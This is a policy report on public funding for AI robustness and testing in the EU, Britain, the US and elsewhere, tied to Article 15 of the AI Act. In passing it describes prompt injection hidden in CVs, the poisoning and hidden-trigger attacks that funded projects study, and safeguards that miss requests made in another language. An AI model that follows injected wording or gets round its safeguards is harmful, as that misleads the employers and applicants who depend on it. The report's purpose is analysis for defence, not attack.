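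Ideal-ist's *Software Engineering for AI and generative AI* describes a related 2025 call that funded tools for building AI software. Applicants could work on new testing methods and on protection against poisoned training data, though much of the call text concerned developer productivity. Projects should reach technology readiness level 6. Three of the 56 proposals won funding. A smaller call in the same round offered €7 million for ways to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and two of its 28 proposals succeeded. Such methods may help companies that build on language models, but Article 15 does not apply to the models themselves.

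SecureAI, which closed in September 2026, again covers attacks (poisoning, hidden triggers and adversarial inputs), as well as ways to train and run models without exposing confidential data. The Competence Centre's notice requires work "in compliance with the AI Act". NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), a summary by Germany's coordination centre for cybersecurity, puts the grants at €3 million to €4 million. SecureAI is an innovation action, a type of grant that the EU uses for more mature technology. The EU pays all of non-profit participants' costs but only 70% of companies' costs. A small provider with a €500,000 share of the work would have to pay €150,000 itself.

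| Call | Budget | Proposals and projects | Readiness level, start to end | Main duty in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of robust AI systems (2023) | €12 million | 54 proposals; money for two or three projects | Research action, for less mature technology | Attacks (paragraph 5) |
| Explainable and Robust AI (2024) | €15 million | 131 proposals; three selected | 2–3 to 4–5 | Errors and changing conditions (paragraph 4), for projects that chose robustness |
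| Software Engineering for AI and generative AI (2025) | €15 million | 56 proposals; three selected | 4 to 6 | Poisoning (paragraph 5), as one of many subjects |
| SecureAI (2026) | €21.2 million | Four or five projects expected | Innovation action, for more mature technology | Attacks (paragraph 5) |

The three calls with "robust" or "robustness" in their full titles total €48.2 million. The two on attacks account for €33.2 million (69%). The remaining €15 million covers natural changes, though part of it may have gone to explainability. Most of this research therefore doesn't address the kind of change an employer faces when applicants start using a new CV template. Most of the money has gone to research on resisting attacks, a duty that some systems can now meet through the Cyber Resilience Act instead, although their providers will still need defences.

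None of the four calls lists a test procedure for Article 15 among its expected outcomes. Applicants could propose one, and some of the methods for detecting attacks may be developed into tests. But a project can meet every expected outcome by producing a more robust model, without giving other providers a way to measure the robustness of their own models.

### What the 2026–2027 work programmes add

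The Commission has planned a good deal more money for AI in 2026 and 2027, most of it for other purposes. Ideal-ist put the budget for digital topics at €678.3 million, spread over 20 calls in 2026 and 13 in 2027. That sum covers trustworthy AI along with robotics, virtual worlds and cloud computing, among other topics. For the January 2026 calls, EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reported €221.8 million for trustworthy AI services, data services and the EU's strategic autonomy. That figure may overstate the funding for trustworthy AI, because it includes data services that could be unrelated to it.

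One of the 2026 topics, a call on access to data, is meant to produce "AI-driven compliance technologies and regulatory tools", according to slides on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website. Such tools could reduce paperwork, but completing a compliance file would still require test results.

The programmes also include a €90 million call on AI in science, which EUbusiness described as supporting trustworthy applications in fields such as advanced materials, agriculture and healthcare. Research tools are useful for studying failures, but AI that helps a chemist choose the next experiment is usually not a high-risk system, and a robustness test for it might not suit software that diagnoses patients.

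### What funded projects do

*EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), introduces six projects that the agency manages. It describes their aims and planned trials but gives no results.

AIXPERT comes from the same group of calls as "Explainable and Robust AI". According to CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, a Greek organisation leads the project, with 16 participants elsewhere, including in Barcelona and Toronto. The partners are building a platform that can run AI models of different designs and explain their outputs consistently. One part of the platform manages the AI agents and their sources of knowledge, and another manages the conversation with the user. The partners also plan a framework for assessing trustworthiness.

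AIXPERT's five trials include one in recruitment, so the project may produce something the CV-sorting company can use. But its main subject is explanation, and robustness is one of several aims. A clear explanation may help a recruiter notice a bad ranking, but the ranking still changes whenever applicants switch CV templates.

TRUMAN is closer to Article 15(5). Its team is developing defences against attacks on the security, privacy and fairness of AI systems, from data collection to daily use. The team plans to test them in marketing, IT security, finance and healthcare, and to publish guidelines for building robust systems. High-risk systems are common in healthcare and include some in finance, such as credit scoring, but most marketing software is not high-risk. Trials in marketing are probably easier to arrange because errors there don't endanger people's health.

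Tamponi and colleagues argued that general standards need a further layer for each field, and FAITH addresses this problem. Its researchers are developing a method for assessing trustworthiness and will try it in seven areas, including robotics, education, transport and healthcare. The evaluation has two phases, meant to carry knowledge from one sector to another. If that works, a notified body might reuse much of an assessment method when it moves from hospital software to robots. If it doesn't, the EU will have to pay for separate methods, including for most of the market, which the seven areas don't cover.

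Between 2019 and 2022, a team funded by Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, developed cybersecurity solutions for self-driving cars. The team's plan for using the results grew from about eight pages in the proposal to 47 midway through the project and 117 at the end. By the time the European Court of Auditors examined the project, nobody had brought the results to market, and the Commission had no evidence that the work had continued. The auditors chose this case from a sample of ten as an example of a weak outcome, so it doesn't establish how often projects fail. They were also looking mainly for commercial use, and research that never becomes a product can still help testers find where cars are vulnerable.

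### Counting the money for AI

In its AI plans, the Commission committed to spending €1 billion a year on AI research and innovation from 2021 to 2027, through Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure and the adoption of technology. Counts of the spending differ on whether it has kept this commitment.

| Who counted | Period | Amount | What the figure includes |
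|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | 2021–2022 | €1.4 billion | Signed grants with an AI term in the project title |
| European Commission | 2021–2022 | Over €3 billion | Money for AI in published calls |
| European Research Executive Agency | Since 2014 | Over €1.7 billion | The agency's own projects with an AI term in the title, abstract or keywords |

The Commission's total is more than twice the auditors' for the same two years. By the auditors' figure, the Commission missed its €2 billion target by €0.6 billion, mainly because the EU adopted Horizon Europe late and signed few AI grants in 2021. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had exceeded the target. It counted the money in calls for proposals, including some that researchers would not receive until later, and used a detailed analysis of where AI appears in Horizon Europe. This method can pick up projects that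 use AI only as a tool, whereas the auditors searched project titles and would miss a project on reliable vision for trains if its title contained no AI term.

The third total has a different scope. The European Research Executive Agency, one of several bodies that manage EU grants, searched for over fifty terms and found more than 1,200 projects. It considered about half of them potentially very relevant to AI research. Its examples include MAMBO, in which researchers use AI to monitor species and habitats, and a project on synthetic voices for people with hearing loss. These projects are unlikely to produce a test for high-risk systems.

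About 75% of the agency's projects, by number rather than funding, belong to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund the training of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Training matters for robustness in the long run because notified bodies and companies will have to hire people who can test AI. However, doctoral students choose their research questions with their supervisors, and the EU doesn't tell them to fill gaps in Article 15. The agency's total also excludes all six projects described by HaDEA, because a different agency manages them.

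The €1 billion target covers all AI, and the €1.7 billion total mixes research on AI with research that uses it, so neither shows how much the EU spends on robustness. CORDIS doesn't provide that figure either. The auditors found that it labelled only five of their ten sampled AI projects as AI, and that users could not search by narrower subjects within the field.

### A rough estimate for robustness

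A crude estimate is possible from the budgets of calls that closed between 2023 and 2026. The narrow version counts the three calls named for robustness:

€12 million + €15 million + €21.2 million = €48.2 million, or about €12 million a year

The broad version adds the calls on software engineering (€15 million) and on the assessment of general-purpose AI (€7 million). It also adds "Efficient trustworthy AI", a 2023 call for which slides from EKT, Greece's national documentation centre, give a budget of €35 million:

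€48.2 million + €15 million + €7 million + €35 million = €105.2 million, or about €26 million a year

These sums are 1.2% and 2.6% of the target of €1 billion a year over four years. The choice of denominator adds to the uncertainty. If AI spending continued at the €0.7 billion a year that the auditors found for 2021 and 2022, the shares would be 1.7% and 3.8%. At the Commission's rate of €1.5 billion a year, they would be 0.8% and 1.8%. The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest.

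Both sums could be too high or too low, so the range between them is not a statistical margin of error. They count budgets, and the EU may have awarded more or less. For instance, three grants of the expected €7.5 million under "Explainable and Robust AI" would cost €22.5 million, 50% more than the €15 million budget. Both sums include money for explainability, which inflates them, and the broad one also includes a great deal of general software research. But both omit national research budgets, doctoral projects, robustness work within medical or transport projects, and at least one other relevant call, on robust generative AI for robots, which Ideal-ist lists for 2025.

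The estimate suggests only that calls the Commission expressly devoted to robustness make up a small part of its AI funding, probably a few per cent. A better figure would require reading the project descriptions and deciding, for each work package, whether the researchers are studying robustness and to what kind of change. Two people should classify a sample independently so that readers can see how often they disagree.

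### What the auditors recommended and what the Commission refused

The Commission could have collected much of this information as it awarded the grants. The auditors reported that it had not systematically labelled AI projects between 2014 and 2020 and had set up a labelling system only for Horizon Europe. It had no performance targets or indicators for AI grants. After Horizon 2020 projects ended, it did not collect data on what became of their results. No single body coordinated AI projects across the EU's departments and agencies. In one case, the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI without coordination between the teams.

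The auditors recommended that, by the end of 2025, the Commission label AI spending by the same criteria across the whole EU budget, and set measurable targets for AI and monitor them. The Commission rejected both recommendations. It argued that the EU institutions had agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that tracking anything else without a legal basis would burden grant holders and national authorities. It also considered special indicators for AI unnecessary because Horizon Europe already collects data on publications and patents, and argued that such indicators might soon be out of date.

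The objection about burden has some force for the EU budget as a whole, because national and regional authorities spend much of it. It is weaker for Horizon Europe, where the Commission says it already analyses the use of AI in every part of the programme. Adding a robustness label there would probably take Commission staff some work but require no new law.

Publications and patents are also poor indicators for this purpose. The auditors found that AI projects under Horizon 2020 produced fewer patent applications per euro than the programme as a whole, and concluded that the EU needs more applied research. But a good robustness test is most valuable if every provider can use it freely, which is a reason not to patent it. A better indicator would be whether a standards committee, a notified body or a company has adopted a project's method.

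The Commission accepted that it should find out more about what happens to project results. Under Horizon Europe, grant holders must update their plans for using results during and after the project. The Commission also promised a questionnaire one to four years after each grant ends. For a project from the 2023 security call that finishes in mid-2027, answers would arrive between 2028 and 2031. They could show whether the money was well spent, but would arrive too late to redirect research towards gaps that providers face in December 2027.

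The member states took a position between the auditors and the Commission. In conclusions adopted after the audit, the Council of the European Union (2024) welcomed both the report and the Commission's replies. It agreed with the auditors that AI research needs measurable targets and indicators, according to an announcement republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. But it wanted the indicators to add no burden for grant holders, member states or the bodies that run the programmes. The Commission can therefore do very little, because almost any new indicator requires someone to report data.

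### The budget from 2028

In July 2025, the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe in the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The current programme's original budget was about €95 billion. Both figures cover every field of research, and the share for robust AI in the next programme will depend on work programmes that the Commission has yet to adopt.

A larger programme would come too late to help the first providers that have to comply. If the Commission adopted a suitable topic in January 2028 and the process took as long as for SecureAI, the projects would end in the second half of 2032, more than four years after the duties for Annex III systems start to apply. Any new test methods that Horizon Europe contributes before December 2027 will have to come from projects already under way.

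## Public funding outside the European Union

Providers can use a published robustness test whichever country paid for it, so research funded by Britain, the United States or South Korea could help them meet the AI Act's duties. Whether it does depends on what these governments pay researchers to test. In Britain, most of the money set aside for testing goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rather than to systems that sort CVs or read scans. The United States has also been shifting toward testing frontier models.

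### Dangerous abilities and reliable performance

People who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities want to know the most it can do, for example whether it could help an amateur break into a company's network. They give the model tools, try many prompts and repeat each attempt, because a real attacker would do the same. People who test a hiring or medical system want to know how it usually performs, so they collect cases like those it will handle in use and count the errors.

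Suppose a model breaks into a test network in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance is about 87%, so the model is dangerous if someone is willing to keep trying. A diagnostic system that errs in 2% of cases has the same chance of making at least one error in 100 patients, but a hospital whose doctors err in 4% of cases might still want it.

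The two kinds of test also have different weaknesses. If testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, someone with better prompts may still succeed later, whereas the reliability of a performance test depends on its sample.

Results on attacks carry over best from frontier models to high-risk systems. If testers find wording that makes a language model ignore its instructions, a company that built its CV-sorting software on that model should expect applicants to hide the same wording in their CVs. The company still has to test its finished product, because the model is only one part of it. Testing software carries over too, since the company could use a tool written for frontier models to test its product with its own job applications.

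A hacking test, however, doesn't measure whether a model still ranks job applicants reliably when the CV template changes. Measures against misuse can even make a high-risk system worse. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens might refuse to tell a doctor how to treat anthrax.

Frontier testers can also use research on natural robustness. For example, a safeguard that blocks a request in English may miss the same request in Welsh, even if the user chose Welsh for innocent reasons. But much hiring software contains no language model, so little except the statistical methods carries over between testing that software and testing frontier models.

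### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. It also publishes Inspect, a free software package for running such tests. Its research covers misuse in cyberattacks, the strength of models' safeguards, whether systems behave as intended, and whether people can control them if they don't. Its research on how society can stay resilient as critical sectors adopt AI is more closely related to high-risk uses.

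The institute can also award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that its first Challenge Fund had a total of £5 million and a limit of £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at that limit. Applicants could study topics such as misuse or human oversight of autonomous systems.

According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government allocated the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at the present rate of spending. On 24 October 2026 the government added £120 million, which would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the purposes of the new money as testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards.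 Providers of high-risk systems badly need standards, but the institute has worked mostly with frontier models, so its standards will probably concern those.

The rest of the package has a similar emphasis. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats. The item closest to a high-risk use is a £15 million prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, initially in healthcare. The prize rewards people for building these systems, so others will have to test them.

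None of this money goes toward enforcing a binding duty on the developers whose models the institute tests. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. A company can release a model without showing it to the institute first, or even if its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. The committee also listed the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims among ten gaps in the British framework.

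The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government soon afterwards tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. If the clause passes, the institute's tests could acquire legal weight, but the government is unlikely to use these powers on software that employers use to sort CVs.

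Britain regulates high-risk uses of AI through older or narrower laws. Diagnostic software must meet the medical device regulations. An employer whose hiring software discriminates may be liable under the Equality Act 2010. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than either, because its safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Testers can measure a vehicle against that standard, whereas Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets no comparison with human performance. British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU must also comply with the AI Act, so British research can help them meet EU requirements even where British law has no equivalent.

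### Safeguarded AI and mathematical proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that other British funders might consider too risky. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, has a budget of £59 million, or about £17 million a year. This is more than the EU calls named for robustness provide, which is roughly €12 million a year.

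The programme's aim is to replace some testing with proof. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she wrote as programme director, starts from the observation that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. Her proposed remedy has several steps:

- People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the thing they want to control, such as a power grid, together with its surroundings.
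- They write a specification, which states the acceptable behaviour, for instance a maximum probability of a blackout.
- AI systems search for a controller that meets the specification and for a certificate, which is a mathematical object that proves it.
- A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

Nobody has to trust the AI that did the searching, because the checker would reject a faulty certificate.

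One kind of certificate that ARIA's researchers study is called a supermartingale. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state the grid can be in. V must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every blackout state, and from any other state its expected value must not rise at the next step. If all three conditions hold, then:

probability of ever reaching a blackout ≤ V(starting state)

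If V is 0.001 in the starting state, the risk of a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000. Finding V is much harder than checking the conditions, but a neural network can learn to find it.

A tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a similar claim. The proof needs no trials, but it holds only in the mathematical model. If the model omits a type of storm, the guarantee does not cover that storm. The method is therefore more promising for a grid, where engineers know the physics, than for recruitment, where no one can write equations for how next year's applicants will word their CVs or formally specify a good candidate.

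ARIA had planned to train specialised AI models to use the programme's tools, but general models improved so fast that it cancelled this part and moved £18 million into the tools themselves. The programme now has two technical areas. The first, Tooling, covers mathematical theory, the software that stores and checks proofs, ways for people to steer and audit the work, and the social question of who decides which risks are acceptable. This area was fully funded by May 2026. Its theory teams work on abstract problems, such as the mathematics of combining small models into larger ones. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several of their projects as closed.

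The second area, Applications, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Teams that build and verify security-critical software can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. Other teams attack the software. To focus on this work, ARIA dropped a planned second round of grants for physical systems, though it let the first round finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how the chains work.

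The cancelled round would probably have come closest to the AI Act's high-risk uses, which include safety components in critical infrastructure. Ammann still hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme is due to end in the month the Annex III duties begin, so others will have to do most of the work of applying the tools in those sectors.

### Grants from the British research councils

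UKRI, which combines Britain's seven research councils with two other funding bodies, is the public body most likely to fund research on high-risk uses. It plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over four years. One of its goals for 2031 is to have "validated, assured systems" in use in regulated sectors, with demonstrable safety and fairness. It intends to bring researchers, regulators and users together in single funding programmes, which might prevent projects from producing code that assessors cannot use. But its strategy does not reserve a sum for the 2031 goal, and also has to cover skills, computing power and support for start-ups.

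UKRI's first big investment under the strategy is in basic research. Two laboratories, led by Oxford and University College London, will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* announcement. They are looking for new kinds of AI that would be cheaper and more dependable than today's. David Barber, who leads the London laboratory, named inaccurate answers as a basic fault of current systems. Each laboratory starts with about £8 million, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. If the research succeeds, providers may one day need fewer safeguards around their models, but the laboratories have no mandate to write test procedures.

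UKRI's earlier Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, worth £33 million, was closer to that need. From 2020, it funded research groups on subjects such as verification, resilience and regulation. It began before the EU proposed the AI Act, so it could not have been aimed at Article 15.

### Measurement at America's standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods for American industry and has no power to regulate AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary.

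NIST nevertheless runs one of the best public tests of a high-risk use. Developers of face recognition software submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of government photographs and publishes the results by name. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and compared error rates across demographic groups. Many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Buyers can use the results to choose a product, and developers can compare themselves with competitors. NIST has maintained the test for decades.

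Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that at least $55 million of it is for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, concentrates on the security risks of advanced models. Britain's institute has roughly nine times as much money a year as CAISI at the October 2026 exchange rate.

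By appropriating the $1.85 billion, Congress rejected the administration's proposed cut. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had proposed reducing the agency's budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million. But funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion*. The increase over 2025 went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST.

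The administration's request for 2027 would cut the laboratory programmes by another 14%, to $729.2 million, and raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The House of Representatives' version would give the laboratories slightly less than the request. NIST plans to protect AI, cybersecurity and measurement services, so the cuts may fall mainly on other work. But more of NIST's budget would go to frontier models, while the laboratories where it develops methods for everything else would shrink. The fiscal year began in October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November.

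Congress is also considering a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee approved several other AI bills on the same day. Three of them would have NIST produce guidelines, documentation resources or a system for tracking flaws in AI, all voluntary.

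NIST has two newer centres, one for AI in manufacturing and one for AI in critical infrastructure. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the centres would carry out its work for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Their fields overlap with the EU's high-risk categories, so methods for checking AI in factories or utilities would be useful to European providers. However, the Genesis Mission is meant to accelerate innovation.

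### American science and defence research

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with a private foundation, Open Philanthropy, and awarded the first $10.9 million in 2023. The programme supports research on systems that contain machine learning and must stay safe in use, including in conditions their designers did not foresee. Applicants had to say how they would establish safety with evidence or mathematical proof, which is close to what Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires of providers.

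The programme was small, and NSF's finances have been unstable since. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion in 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes AI and cybersecurity among the subjects that the whole agency supports, but does not list safe learning-enabled systems separately. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that, alongside the new money for AI, the White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July that federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027. Researchers who use AI to make discoveries therefore have better funding prospects than those who study why it fails.

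The American military has paid for research on robustness for longer than most civilian agencies have. Its research agency, DARPA, started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways of checking vehicles and other machines that keep learning after their design is finished. A second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied defences against adversarial examples and produced open software that civilian providers can also use to test such defences. DARPA followed it in 2025 with a programme to find weaknesses in AI-enabled battlefield systems by attacking them.

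In an older DARPA programme, researchers mathematically verified parts of the software of real machines, including a helicopter that carries people, and the verified parts withstood long attacks by experts, as Ammann recounts. These parts were conventional programs without machine learning, and the proofs took so much labour that few others copied the approach. ARIA is now funding research in the hope that AI can do that labour.

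Defence research also supports a requirement, although an internal one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, required rigorous checks and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The office that oversees such tests has since become smaller, after the defence secretary ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. Publicly funded research may therefore produce better tests that the Pentagon lacks the staff to supervise. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, so European providers benefit from this research only if the methods are published and suit civilian conditions.

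### American duties on high-risk uses

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Sector regulators impose the strictest duties. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, usually requires evidence that diagnostic software is safe and effective, or equivalent to a product already on the market, before a company can sell it. A good public test of diagnostic software would therefore help companies in both the United States and the European Union.

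Employment law covers much less. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent audit of hiring software every year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum. Such an audit could find serious unfairness and still miss that half the ranking changes when applicants switch to a new CV template. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems also targeted discrimination, and the legislature later postponed it.

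Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. CAISI's kind of research could help companies meet these duties, though the law does not require them to use the centre's methods. In June, according to Roll Call, Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a federal framework that combined rules on frontier safety with limits on many state AI laws. Congress has not passed it.

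### South Korea, Canada and Singapore

South Korea comes closest to the EU's combination of public money and binding rules. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places duties on companies that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and energy. These companies must have a plan for managing risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, and provide human supervision. They must also keep records of what they did to make the system safe and reliable. Under the Act, they should try to obtain testing and certification in advance, but this is not mandatory.

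The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Like Article 15, the Act sets no numerical threshold for reliability, so Korean companies face the same question as European ones about what counts as reliable enough, almost two years earlier. The government proposed to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's amount. This figure covers computing power, industry and training as well as research, so it does not show how much would go to robustness.

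The Canadian government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, mainly to study the risks of advanced AI. A bill then before Parliament would have set legal requirements for high-impact AI systems, including some used in hiring and healthcare, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Singapore has relied on voluntary testing. It put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. Its government developed AI Verify, a free toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems for robustness, fairness and explainability. In 2025 a foundation that the government had set up for the toolkit paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testers, who examined the finished applications rather than the underlying models. Testing of this kind is much closer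 to what a European provider has to do than testing for dangerous abilities is, although no general AI law in Singapore requires it.

### Funding and duties compared

The amounts in the table cover different periods and kinds of work, so they do not show which country spends most on robustness.

| Country and funder | Public money | Main object | Binding duties in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
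| UK: AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Frontier models | None on developers; a clause on inspection and testing proposed in October 2026 |
| UK: ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mid-2024 to 2027 | Verified software, at present for cybersecurity | No general duty to supply proofs |
| UK: UKRI | £1.6 billion over four years, for all AI | Mixed; assured systems in regulated sectors are one goal | Laws on medical devices, equality and self-driving vehicles |
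| US: NIST | At least $55 million for AI in 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI | Measurement in general; frontier models at CAISI | Sector rules; some state and city laws |
| US: NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | First awards of $10.9 million in 2023 | Systems that contain machine learning, whatever their use | Sector rules |
| US: DARPA | Several programmes since 2017 | Military systems | The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons |
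| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won proposed for all AI in 2026 | Mixed | AI Basic Act, for high-impact uses; no fines in the first year |
| Canada: AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years | Advanced AI | Sector rules; the bill on high-impact systems lapsed in 2025 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million from 2022 | Trust technologies and AI safety | Sector rules; AI Verify is voluntary |

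## Testing facilities and tests in real-world conditions

Like Singapore, the EU pays for tests of AI products as well as for research. It co-funds four testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs), where developers can try a product in realistic surroundings. The AI Act also creates two schemes for testing before sale: regulatory sandboxes and testing in real-world conditions. People often confuse TEFs, sandboxes and real-world testing because one product may go through all three after its laboratory evaluation.

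### Four kinds of test

In a laboratory evaluation, developers run a system on stored data or in a simulation. The CV-sorting company could take last year's applications, convert them to a new template and count how many rankings change. The test doesn't affect who gets hired, and the company doesn't need a regulator's permission to run it.

A testing facility sells developers access to equipment, specialist staff and a setting similar to the one where the product is meant to be used. The developer remains in charge of the product.

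In a regulatory sandbox, the provider and a national authority agree on a plan, and the authority then supervises development and testing for a limited time. Sandboxes can be physical, digital or a mixture, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

Testing in real-world conditions is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Real applicants or patients take part, so the system's mistakes can harm them.

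| Kind of test | Who has to agree | Time limit | Legal weight of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluation | No authority | None | Ordinary evidence |
| Testing facility | The facility, as seller | Set by contract | Ordinary evidence |
| Regulatory sandbox | A national authority | A limited period, which the authority can extend | Assessors must take the exit report "positively into account" |
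| Testing in real-world conditions | The market surveillance authority | Six months, with one extension of six months | Ordinary evidence |

Ordinary evidence can go into the provider's technical documentation, where an assessor judges it on its merits.

### Regulatory sandboxes

According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), regulatory sandboxes began in Britain in 2016 for financial technology. The European Commission's *Article 58* sets out the AI Act's version, in which small companies normally take part free of charge and the authority must answer an application within three months. A sandbox does not relax the Act's requirements, but the authorities may not fine a provider for infringing the Act if it follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

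At the end of a sandbox project, the authority writes an exit report on the provider's activities and their results. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act*, providers may use the report in a conformity assessment, and assessors must view it favourably to speed up the procedure. This is much weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates, since a notified body could still refuse a certificate despite a good exit report.

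Marcelin reports that only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox started with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025. The common EU rules for sandboxes were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on them.

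The European Union's Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for member states to have a sandbox running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and a company applies at once, the authority may take until 2 November 2027 to reply. The duties for Annex III systems begin a month later, so the sandbox would come too late to help companies with their first product, though it could help with later ones.

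The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If the CV-sorting company builds on another firm's language model, it will probably have to apply to a national sandbox.

Marcelin warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that providers may pick the least demanding sandbox. Providers have more reason to do this because, under the Act, participation in any country's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. But this rule also means that a small company does not have to repeat the exercise in 27 countries.

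Sandboxes could also help companies that never enter one. Under Article 58, sandboxes are meant to support the development of tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After supervising a dozen systems, an authority might know which tests reveal faults and could publish those tests. An exit report on a single product is less useful to others, and the provider may want to keep it confidential.

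### The conditions for a real-world test

Suppose the CV-sorting company wants to try its software on live applications at a large employer, without joining a sandbox. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, it has to take these steps:

- It writes a plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring of the test.
- It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
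- It registers the test in an EU database under a unique number. Tests for policing and border control go into a non-public section.
- If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a legal representative inside.
- It finishes within six months. It may continue for up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand.

The applicants must also consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* requires the company to tell them clearly what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause before they take part. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the employer must be able to disregard or reverse the software's output. The police may test without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people concerned.

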